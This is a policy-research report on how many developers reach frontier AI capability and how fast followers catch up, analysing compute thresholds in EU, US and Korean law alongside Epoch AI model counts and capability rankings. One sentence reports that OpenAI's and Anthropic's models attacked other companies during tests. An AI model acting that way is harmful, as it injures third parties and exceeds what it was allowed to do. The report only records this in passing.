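# How many developers reach frontier AI capability, and how fast followers catch up

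## The assumption that few firms build frontier models, and the rules that rest on it

A frontier AI model is one that is at least as capable as any other model released by a given date. The European Union, South Korea, California and New York have adopted rules that put safety duties on developers of very large models but not on most other developers. These rules work only if a small, identifiable group of firms can build frontier models, so that duties on them cover most of the risk. This assumption is the few-developers premise.

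The assumption that few firms build frontier models was easy to believe in the spring of 2024. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found only a few models at the leading edge of scale. They also found that once one developer had trained a model of a given size, others followed at an increasing rate. Whether the assumption still holds depends on how many developers follow and how soon.

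### Terms and measures

Most of these rules pick out models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A language model consists of parameters, also called weights: numbers that training adjusts again and again while the model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For some large models of the "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the approximation

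C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and about 17 trillion training tokens comes to roughly 10^25 FLOP, the figure on which European law turns. Developers can also start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the Commission's own assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, half of it used), 10,000 chips would get to 10^25 in a little over three weeks.

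Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and nobody can test capability until afterwards. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". One reason it is imperfect is that algorithmic efficiency improves, so reaching a given level of capability takes less compute over time. The models that developers can train just under a fixed compute threshold therefore become more capable every year. Another reason is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives the second developer some of the benefit of the compute that the first developer paid for.

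A fixed compute threshold is a set number of FLOP above which legal duties apply. A frontier-relative threshold moves with the largest training run to date, and might be set at one tenth of that run's compute. All the legal thresholds below are fixed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that fixed thresholds will cover a growing number of new models each year, while the number covered by relative thresholds will stay roughly level.

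A follower is a developer whose best model matches a level that another developer reached earlier. The lag is the time between the two events. If one firm reaches a level in January and another matches it in July, the lag is six months. The score gap is the difference in points between the frontier and the follower on the same date. The lag and the score gap don't always change together. If the frontier speeds up while the score gap stays constant, the lag shrinks.

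Followers also differ in whether they release closed models, which are available only through the developer's service or a partner's, or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because many such releases leave out the training data or full code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. The weights matter most to a regulator because a developer cannot recall them and users can retrain them to remove safeguards. When Rahman and his co-authors conducted their survey, the open-weight model with the most training compute was Falcon-180B, which used about a fifth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 and well under 10^25 FLOP.

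Capability is harder to put on a single scale than compute. Epoch AI attempts this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score based on results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an unknown capability k, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty d and a slope a, which describes how sharply results rise with capability. The expected result is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(k − d))). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore get half marks. Models far above that level should all get nearly full marks, so the benchmark can no longer separate them. Epoch AI estimates k, d and a together by finding the values that best reproduce all the known results. This allows it to compare two models that never took the same test, provided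 that other models' results link the tests. The zero point and the unit are conventions, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The index also shares the benchmarks' faults, chiefly that developers can train on public questions. Some evaluators avoid this with held-out tests, whose questions are not public.

### Three claims inside the premise

The assumption that few firms build frontier models combines claims about how many developers there are, how long followers take to catch up, and how much a frontier model costs to build. Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily weaken the others.

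The claim about number is that few developers are at or near the frontier. This must be true for a regulator to supervise firms individually, with staff who read each firm's risk assessments, talk to its engineers and run their own tests. The EU's AI Office plans on this kind of contact and expects discussions with the makers of the largest models to start early in development. An office can probably do this for five or ten firms, but with sixty it would have to check a sample or rely on the firms' paperwork. Counts of models and developers can be used to test the claim.

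The assumption that followers take a long time to catch up supports the idea that there will be time to prepare. If a dangerous capability appears first at a supervised firm and stays there for two years, governments can study that firm's tests, repair vulnerable systems and write further rules before a less careful developer catches up. Some draft rules assume this time will be available. The California State Assembly's committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, describes an audit requirement that would not begin until 2030, so that an industry of AI auditors could grow first. Measurements of the lag are needed to determine whether governments have years or months.

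A law can exempt firms below some level of revenue without any loss of safety if only very rich companies can pay for a frontier model. Whether that condition holds depends on both the cost of setting a new capability record and the cost of matching last year's, which can move in opposite directions.

Suppose that six firms lead and a dozen others trail them by four months. Supervising the six is workable, but the time to prepare has nearly gone. Or suppose that a record-setting model costs a billion dollars and that a follower can match it a year later for ten million. A revenue exemption is then harmless at the frontier and leaky just behind it. (Both cases are invented, to show how the claims come apart.)

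### The European Union's line

The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. The Commission interprets the lower tier as starting at around 10^23 FLOP. Providers in this tier must document their models and have a copyright policy. The upper tier covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose providers must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the lower-tier duties, unless the model is in the upper tier.

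Article 51 gives two routes into the upper tier. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The Commission can therefore place a strong follower in the upper tier even if its training compute stays below the threshold.

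A provider can contest the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning, possibly before training starts, that a model will cross the threshold, and it may argue in the same notification that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Citing safeguards does not help, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

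Providers' compute totals include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data they later discard. They exclude failed experiments and, in distillation, the compute that trained the stronger "parent" model. This matters a good deal for followers, because a developer that distills another firm's model counts the compute used to generate its private training text but not the much larger amount used to train the other firm's model.

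Under the guidelines, the Commission also regards a developer who modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the extra training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Above that threshold, the modifier takes on the upper-tier duties. The reasoning is that a change of that size could alter the risks in ways the original provider could not foresee. But smaller changes can matter too. Özcan and colleagues describe the fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards as cheap and easy, and it uses far less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU ultimately decides what the Act means.

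The European Commission expects the bar for "high-impact capabilities", which defines the upper tier, to rise as the best models improve. A follower that matches last year's frontier with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be in that tier, but it can reasonably argue that it doesn't belong there because its model is no longer among the most advanced. This is awkward if the danger comes from a specific capability, such as helping an amateur with a pathogen, because the tenth model with that capability is not obviously safer than the first.

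The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, without the full legislative procedure, and Article 51 requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. It has been slow to use this power. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note had listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act that summer, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose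 models. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models with fines since 2 August 2026.

### The American and Korean lines

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), classifies AI developers by training compute and revenue. A developer that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". If its annual gross revenue also exceeds $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer" and must write, carry out and publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk.

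The revenue threshold exempts smaller firms from only part of the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its model, whatever its revenue. The state can therefore still see a small firm that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, though the firm does not have to provide a framework. A firm that reaches the same capability with less compute is not a frontier developer under the law. These thresholds fit poorly with the harm the law addresses, because California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, including death or serious injury to more than 50 people, which do not depend on the developer's size or the length of its training run.

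New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Illinois' SB 315 is another state measure aimed at frontier developers. South Korea also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, in the decree implementing its AI Basic Act. These 10^26 thresholds are ten times the European one, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in the EU's upper tier but doesn't trigger the duties tied to 10^26 FLOP in California, New York or South Korea.

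President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also used the 10^26 compute threshold, to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule from the last days of the Biden administration, used the same threshold to define "controlled models". The Commerce Department dropped that rule in May 2025, leaving no federal compute threshold for either reporting or export controls.

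### How many firms the lawmakers had in mind

The plainest official statement that few firms build frontier models is in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from December of that year. It says that "a handful of companies" develop models with systemic risk, and that this may change. A later edition, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, repeats the remark almost word for word. The remark describes the market at the time and is not a forecast.

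Both editions make the claim about money only in part. They put the cost of a training run at the 10^25 threshold at tens of millions of euros, but neither argues that this keeps anyone out. That argument would be weak, since a well-funded start-up can raise that much. The claim about time is even less explicit. The closest statement is that the set of covered models may change with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". This seems to assume that society will have had time to adapt to a given level of capability before the law stops treating it as special, but that is an inference, because the Commission does not say how much time it expects.

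The Commission was more definite about modified models. In its guidelines, it acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third test, but calls the test "primarily forward-looking" because the number of modifiers it covers may grow as they use more compute. In its summary of the guidelines, the Commission presents the small number as an advantage, because modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances" and the great majority of developers can build on existing models without the burden of being providers.

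For California, we have to infer the premise from the law's scope. SB 53's official title refers to "large developers", and the revenue threshold makes sense only if most of the danger lies with rich firms. The phrase "select set of developers" comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank's explanation of the law, not from the legislature. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reads the bill the same way, grouping it with New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier SB 1047 as measures for large frontier developers only. The Korean decree and the two abandoned federal rules support the same inference. Their 10^26 FLOP threshold suggests that the drafters wanted to cover only the very largest models, but it doesn't show how many developers they expected to exceed it.

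## Counting models and developers by training compute and by capability

Epoch AI has made the most careful attempt to count what the European Commission calls "a handful of companies". Its census covers publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. By mid-2025 it had found 33 such models from 12 developers. Counting by capability gives different totals and some different names.

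### Finding large models and estimating their compute

Most developers do not publish how much compute they used, so the researchers had to find candidates first and then estimate.

They reviewed all recent releases from seven companies known to own enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. They looked more briefly at other organisations already in their database. To catch lesser-known developers, they searched common language benchmarks and public leaderboards for any model that did at least as well as the weakest of three early models above 10^25 FLOP: GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese developers, they used two Chinese leaderboards and a lower threshold, including any model that beat models just short of 10^25 FLOP. They also checked the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a public repository of open-weight models.

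The leaderboard part of the search finds models that score well, so it would miss a mediocre model that a company trained with 10^25 FLOP and never had tested. GPT-4's scores are also a less useful bar than they were, because small models can now outscore it. In December 2024 Microsoft Research released Phi-4, a small model trained with 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP. In Epoch AI's capability table of May 2026, Phi-4 scores 131 on the ECI, while the original GPT-4, which was trained with more than 20 times as much compute, scores 126. Anyone repeating the search today with the same bar would have to sift through a great many small models.

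Where developers gave enough detail, the researchers estimated compute directly. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B they used the number of parameters and the size of the data set. With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula from the Commission's guidelines gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is the figure in the census. For GPT-4 they worked from the chips and the length of the run, and got 2.1 × 10^25. Inflection, an American start-up, simply reported 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2. For Mistral Large they took the known cost of training and divided it by a cloud provider's price for chips.

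Some estimates rested on less evidence. Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which Epoch AI converted into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, all of it above the EU's threshold. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which works out at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. The researchers counted it anyway, at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, because they assumed that a model better than Inflection-2 had used at least as much compute.

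For closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro there was too little information for any of this, so the researchers imputed compute from benchmark scores. They took models whose compute they knew and fitted, for each benchmark, an S-shaped curve of score against compute. In its simplest form this is the same curve that the ECI uses, with the logarithm of training compute, log C, in place of capability. Solving it for compute gives

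log C = m + (1/b) × ln(s / (1 − s)),

where s is the score as a fraction, m is the value of log C at which a model gets half marks, and b is the steepness. Each benchmark then yields one estimate for the model, and the researchers took the median.

The method works poorly when a model scores close to the maximum on a test. Suppose b is 2 for each tenfold increase in compute (an invented value). A rise in the score from 50% to 52% then raises the compute estimate by about a tenth, but a rise from 95% to 97% raises it by more than 80%. The method also overestimates training compute when a developer gets a high score with little compute. To limit this, the researchers fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. They did not apply the method to "reasoning" models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer.

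The researchers tested the method by leaving out a model whose compute was known, refitting the curves and comparing the estimate with the known value. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0, which is a large error near a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25. When the researchers left out the whole Llama 3 family, a member that had used 6.3 × 10^24 was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. Both models are below the EU's threshold, but the method placed them above it. None of the published tests placed a model below the threshold when it was actually above, which suggests that the census may include a few imputed models that don't belong there.

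The census made the opposite error with GPT-4.5, underestimating its training compute. It imputed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI's May 2026 table gives 3.8 × 10^26, almost six times as much. Both figures exceed the EU's threshold, but only the later one exceeds the American and Korean threshold of 10^26.

Epoch AI included eight of the 33 models on judgement, without a compute figure. For example, it included OpenAI's video generator Sora because Sora outperformed Meta's Movie Gen, which had used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had more hardware than Meta's result seemed to require. Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 entries "high-precision".

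### Thirty-three models from twelve developers

The researchers also listed 22 models that they believe fall below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out. The total would be 55 if all 22 were above the threshold, and 24 if every model with an estimate under 2 × 10^25 FLOP were below it.

The count of 33 models above the threshold dates from mid-2025 and is not a reliable figure for today. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) reports over 30 as of June 2025 and says that developers had announced roughly two such models a month during 2024. At that pace the total would have doubled since, but Epoch AI's census page still gave 33 on 24 November 2026. The database behind the page has kept growing, and Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release.

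Epoch AI's May 2026 table also lists training compute, so it can be used to partly update the census. It includes three models above 10^25 that are missing from the census: xAI's Grok 4 (5.0 × 10^26), OpenAI's GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25). Adding them gives 36 models and makes Alibaba the thirteenth developer. But Epoch AI labels all three estimates "Speculative", meaning they may be off by a factor of 30 in either direction, so it is far from certain that Alibaba belongs in the count.

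The May table has compute estimates for only three models released in 2026, all open-weight models from China: Kimi K2.5, from the start-up Moonshot, and two versions of DeepSeek V4. The column is blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the kind of closed models the law was written for. These very likely exceed 10^25, given how much compute their developers were using two years earlier, but outsiders can no longer show this from published details.

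Twelve developers made the 33 models, and three of them made 19 (OpenAI eight, Google six and Anthropic five). Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese firm Zhipu (now Z.ai) made two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, NVIDIA and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one each. The number of models can rise quickly without any new developer arriving, since OpenAI alone could add several in a year. The number of developers is therefore more useful for estimating how many firms a regulator has to supervise.

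It is also more sensitive to the choice of threshold, because several developers barely qualify. A threshold of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would exclude Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and NVIDIA, leaving eight developers. At 10^26 FLOP, the census has only Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4. The May table adds GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, and Epoch AI describes the Grok 4 training run as the largest known. At most three developers, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore have a known model above 10^26 FLOP. Google is missing only because limited disclosure leaves no compute figure for its recent models.

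The number of models depends partly on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned versions, so the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B add nothing to the total. The researchers based this on legal discussion at the time, which suggested that the EU would treat a fine-tuned model as separate only if the change significantly altered its risks. The Commission's later one-third rule also supports this choice. But the census includes OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, even though the researchers think OpenAI probably built them on an existing model at least as good as GPT-4o. A stricter definition might reduce OpenAI's count from eight models to six, but it would not change the number of developers.

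Fine-tuning also distorts the developer count, because a company can take someone else's open weights, retrain them with modest compute and offer a capable model without appearing in the census. Whether the census should include such a company depends on what the census is for. The company hasn't shown that it can build a frontier model, but it controls one version of a large model and decides which safeguards that version keeps.

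Unreleased models can make the census count too many models or too few. It includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta had announced but was still training, and it cannot include models that nobody has announced. Rahman and colleagues wrote of their 2024 survey that laboratories may keep large models secret and that they did not know how many had done so. A hidden model at OpenAI would not change the number of developers, but a hidden programme at a government laboratory, or at a company that never publishes, would raise it by one. Counting products can overstate the number of developers because, as the same survey noted, a firm may sell a chatbot under its own name that runs on OpenAI's model.

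Rahman and colleagues also said that identifying which organisations could build such models would be useful but was beyond the scope of their search. This is a serious limit, because the few-developers premise concerns who can build a frontier model, and the census covers only developers that have built a large one and disclosed it. Microsoft is on the list of companies with enough hardware, yet none of the 33 models is Microsoft's, so absence from the census doesn't show that a company is unable to train one. The count of 12 developers is best read as a minimum for the number that could have crossed the compute threshold by mid-2025, although one or two may be included only because their compute was overestimated.

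### Developers near the top of the capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a count that doesn't depend on compute. In Epoch AI's table, with data to 28 May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has the highest score, 159.35. The list below gives each developer's best-scoring model and, for comparison, how many models the developer has in the 2025 census.

| Developer | Best-scoring model | ECI | Points behind | Models in the census |
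|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 0 | 8 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 | 2.72 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.18 | 3.17 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.11 | 4.24 | 2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 154.28 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | 7.75 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.16 | 9.19 | 0 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.94 | 9.41 | 2 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.5 | 147.44 | 11.91 | 0 |
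| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.46 | 12.89 | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 135.43 | 23.92 | 2 |

Four developers, all American, are within 5 points of the leader. Eight are within 10 points, and three of those are Chinese. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.00, so a developer within 10 points of the leader in May 2026 had a model about as good as OpenAI's best from the previous summer.

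The 5-point cut-off shouldn't be given much weight, because xAI misses it by only 0.07 points, far less than the uncertainty in a single score. The published interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 155.79 to 167.47, nearly 12 points. Eight developers have a best model whose interval overlaps the leader's, and they are the same eight that are within 10 points. (Overlap is a crude test, because all the scores come from one joint fit and their errors tend to be correlated.) Ten developers are within 13 points of the leader, and the clearest break in the table is the 11-point drop from the tenth to Mistral.

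Even that break may partly reflect which models have scores, because the index covers only models with enough public test results. Mistral's score belongs to a model from May 2025, and a version from August 2025 has none. ByteDance has a language model in the census, but its only entry in the capability table is a video model without a score. DeepSeek's score comes from V3.2, from December 2025, and falls outside the 10-point band. Its newer V4 Pro is in the table without a score, and would need to score only three points higher than V3.2 to bring DeepSeek inside. So eight developers is probably a slight undercount, at least on public benchmarks. Using public benchmarks tends to raise the count, though. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models generally do worse on private tests, and most of the Chinese models here are open-weight.

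Membership of the leading group can also change quickly. In April 2025 Meta's best-scoring new model was Llama 4 Maverick, at 133, about 12 points behind the best model then available. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was within 3 points of the leader on the day of its release. A firm with a very large stock of chips is therefore hard to exclude from this group on the basis of one weak generation of models.

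The order of developers also differs between indexes. On 4 September 2026, the combined index published by the company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with Meta as the third-ranked developer. Google, which was second on the ECI in May, was not among the top three. Because the two indexes use different tests and the rankings are from different dates, it's impossible to tell how much of the difference reflects a real change in the order.

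### Changes of lead

The lead on the ECI changes hands more often than it used to. GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

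Seventeen changes in a little over two years sounds like an open contest. But these are changes between models, and OpenAI often replaced its own leader. Putting the scores in the May 2026 table in order of release date shows which companies held the record:

- OpenAI, from March 2023, with GPT-4
- Google, from February 2024, with an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro
- OpenAI, from May 2024, with GPT-4o
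- Anthropic, from June 2024, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- OpenAI, from September 2024, with the first o1 models
- Google, from March 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro
- OpenAI, from April 2025, with o3 and then GPT-5
- Google, from November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro
- OpenAI, from December 2025, with GPT-5.2 Pro
- Google, from February 2026, with Gemini 3.1 Pro
- OpenAI, from March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Pro and then GPT-5.5 Pro

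The record has passed from one company to another ten times, and only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have ever held it. The last three times Google took the lead, it kept it for between two and three and a half weeks before OpenAI took it back. ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported that Anthropic returned to the top in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. No Chinese developer has led, and neither has Meta or xAI.

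The exact sequence of record holders depends on the edition of the index. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a model's score can shift when new results for other models arrive. In the May table, the February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, released two weeks before Claude 3 Opus, scores higher than GPT-4 and beats Claude 3 Opus by less than a point. The Decoder reported that Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead, so it must have used a slightly different set of scores or models. Some of the other margins are just as small. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that beat the existing record, and OpenAI's scored 0.6 points higher than Anthropic's.

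This history supports a narrow version of the few-developers premise. If "frontier developer" means a company that has set a capability record since 2023, there are only three. The rapid turnover among record holders is evidence that the three are close to one another in capability, but it doesn't show that the group is growing. Regulating only these three may not be enough, because a dangerous capability that emerges in a record-setting model may also be present in one that scores 5 or 10 points lower.

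### Where compute and capability disagree

Counting by training compute and counting by capability are not interchangeable, because more compute does not reliably mean more capability. The relation is strong enough across a single developer's models, or across several years, to make imputation possible, but it does not hold between developers and over a year or two of improving methods. The estimates and scores below all come from the May 2026 table.

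| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 144.9 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 121.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
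| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |

The last three models are below the EU's training-compute threshold. Each scored within 10 points of the world's best model on the day it was released, and Kimi K2.5 scored within 6. Kimi K2.5's estimated compute is less than one eightieth of that of Grok 4, which xAI had released half a year earlier, but Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher. OpenAI's GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 by 12 points with about a sixth of the compute. Better methods account for much of these gains in efficiency, and distillation may account for some.

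The compute estimates for Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are all labelled "Likely", which means they may be wrong by a factor of 10, so any of the three models could be above 10^25. The mismatch doesn't depend on them, though. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 scores 141, ahead of GPT-4.5, and its compute estimate of 3.0 × 10^24 is labelled "Confident", meaning accurate to within a factor of 3. Even three times that estimate would be below 10^25.

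Some models above the compute threshold are no longer advanced. One is Inflection-2, which was among the weak models that Epoch AI used to set the bar for its search. Another is Aramco's Metabrain, with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither has an ECI score, but Mistral Large, with the same estimated compute as Metabrain, scores 121, 38 points below the May 2026 leader and 27 below Kimi K2.5. The provider of such a model could contest its place in the EU's upper tier, whereas the Commission would have to designate a strong model below the threshold to place it in that tier.

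Z.ai is in the census of large-compute developers because of two older models that are no longer its best, GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The later GLM-4.7 is estimated to have used one-eighth as much compute as GLM-4-Plus. Z.ai may have learned to train better models with much less compute. It's also possible that GLM-4-Plus used less than its estimate, which is imputed, because imputation overstates the compute of efficient models.

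Of the 12 developers in the census, six are also among the eight within 10 points of the leader in May 2026: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Z.ai. The other two, Moonshot and Alibaba, are only on the capability list. A regulator covering every developer in the census and every developer within 13 points of the leader would have 16 firms on its list. That is still a manageable number, but it is about twice what either "a handful" or the capability count alone would suggest, and there would be no good reason to include several of them.

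The word "frontier" can refer to training compute or to capability. In its database, Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. The September 2025 edition used the top ten. This kind of definition keeps the number of frontier models small by construction, and it leaves out a highly capable model trained with little compute.

The newest Chinese models are close to the EU's threshold. The May table lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, at an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. The estimate could be off by a factor of 10, so the model may be on either side. DeepSeek could determine which from its own records, and the answer might depend on how much private synthetic data the company generated, since the compute used to generate it also counts.

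It is unclear whether Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 crossed the 10^25 FLOP line. Neither is in the May table, and there are no compute estimates even for their recent predecessors, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2. Moonshot's estimated training compute rose from 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2 in July 2025 to 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and another increase by the same factor would bring it to about 1.1 × 10^25. If Moonshot has continued on that path, it has probably crossed the line by now, some time after its models first came within 10 points of the frontier.

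## Which developers appear in official and company records

A developer knows how much compute it has used, so its declaration to a regulator could settle cases that outside estimates leave uncertain. The EU and New York have each passed a law requiring a public list based partly or wholly on such declarations, but neither list appears to exist yet. Most of the public names come from voluntary codes and companies' own publications, which are weaker evidence of who has built a frontier model.

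### The missing European list

*Article 52*, as posted on the European Commission's website, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the duties for these models began, no such list appears to be public. The notifications that providers must send when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP don't seem to be public either, so outsiders cannot tell how many the Commission has received.

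If the Commission publishes the list, it will name models, so one firm may account for many entries. Models can also leave the list, because a provider may ask the Commission to reassess a designated model after six months, and again six months after a refusal. A model might be absent because its provider successfully contested the presumption, because the Commission is protecting a trade secret, or because nobody told the Commission about it.

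For now, there are only estimates of how many companies have models above the threshold. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, puts the number at 5 to 15 worldwide. Epoch AI's count of 12 developers falls within that range, but the range is wide enough to include a count of six as well.

The Commission has said almost as little about enforcement. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, in two sets. One set concerned safety and security. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary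 of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Sources differ on what those 30 companies represent. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report from October, says the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 firms, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. Mondaq's more specific account ties the number to training summaries, which every provider of a general-purpose model owes, including those in the lower tier. If Mondaq is right, the figure mostly shows how many providers the AI Office had identified but not yet heard from, rather than how many developers are at the frontier.

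In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a Swiss news agency report, named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies from which the European Commission wanted information, after both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. A company's reply to such a request would be good evidence, since the Commission can fine providers for false or misleading answers, but the replies are not public.

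### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The European Commission publishes the names of companies that have signed its code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. In early September 2026, the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as much smaller developers such as Pleias and LINAGORA. According to the page, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

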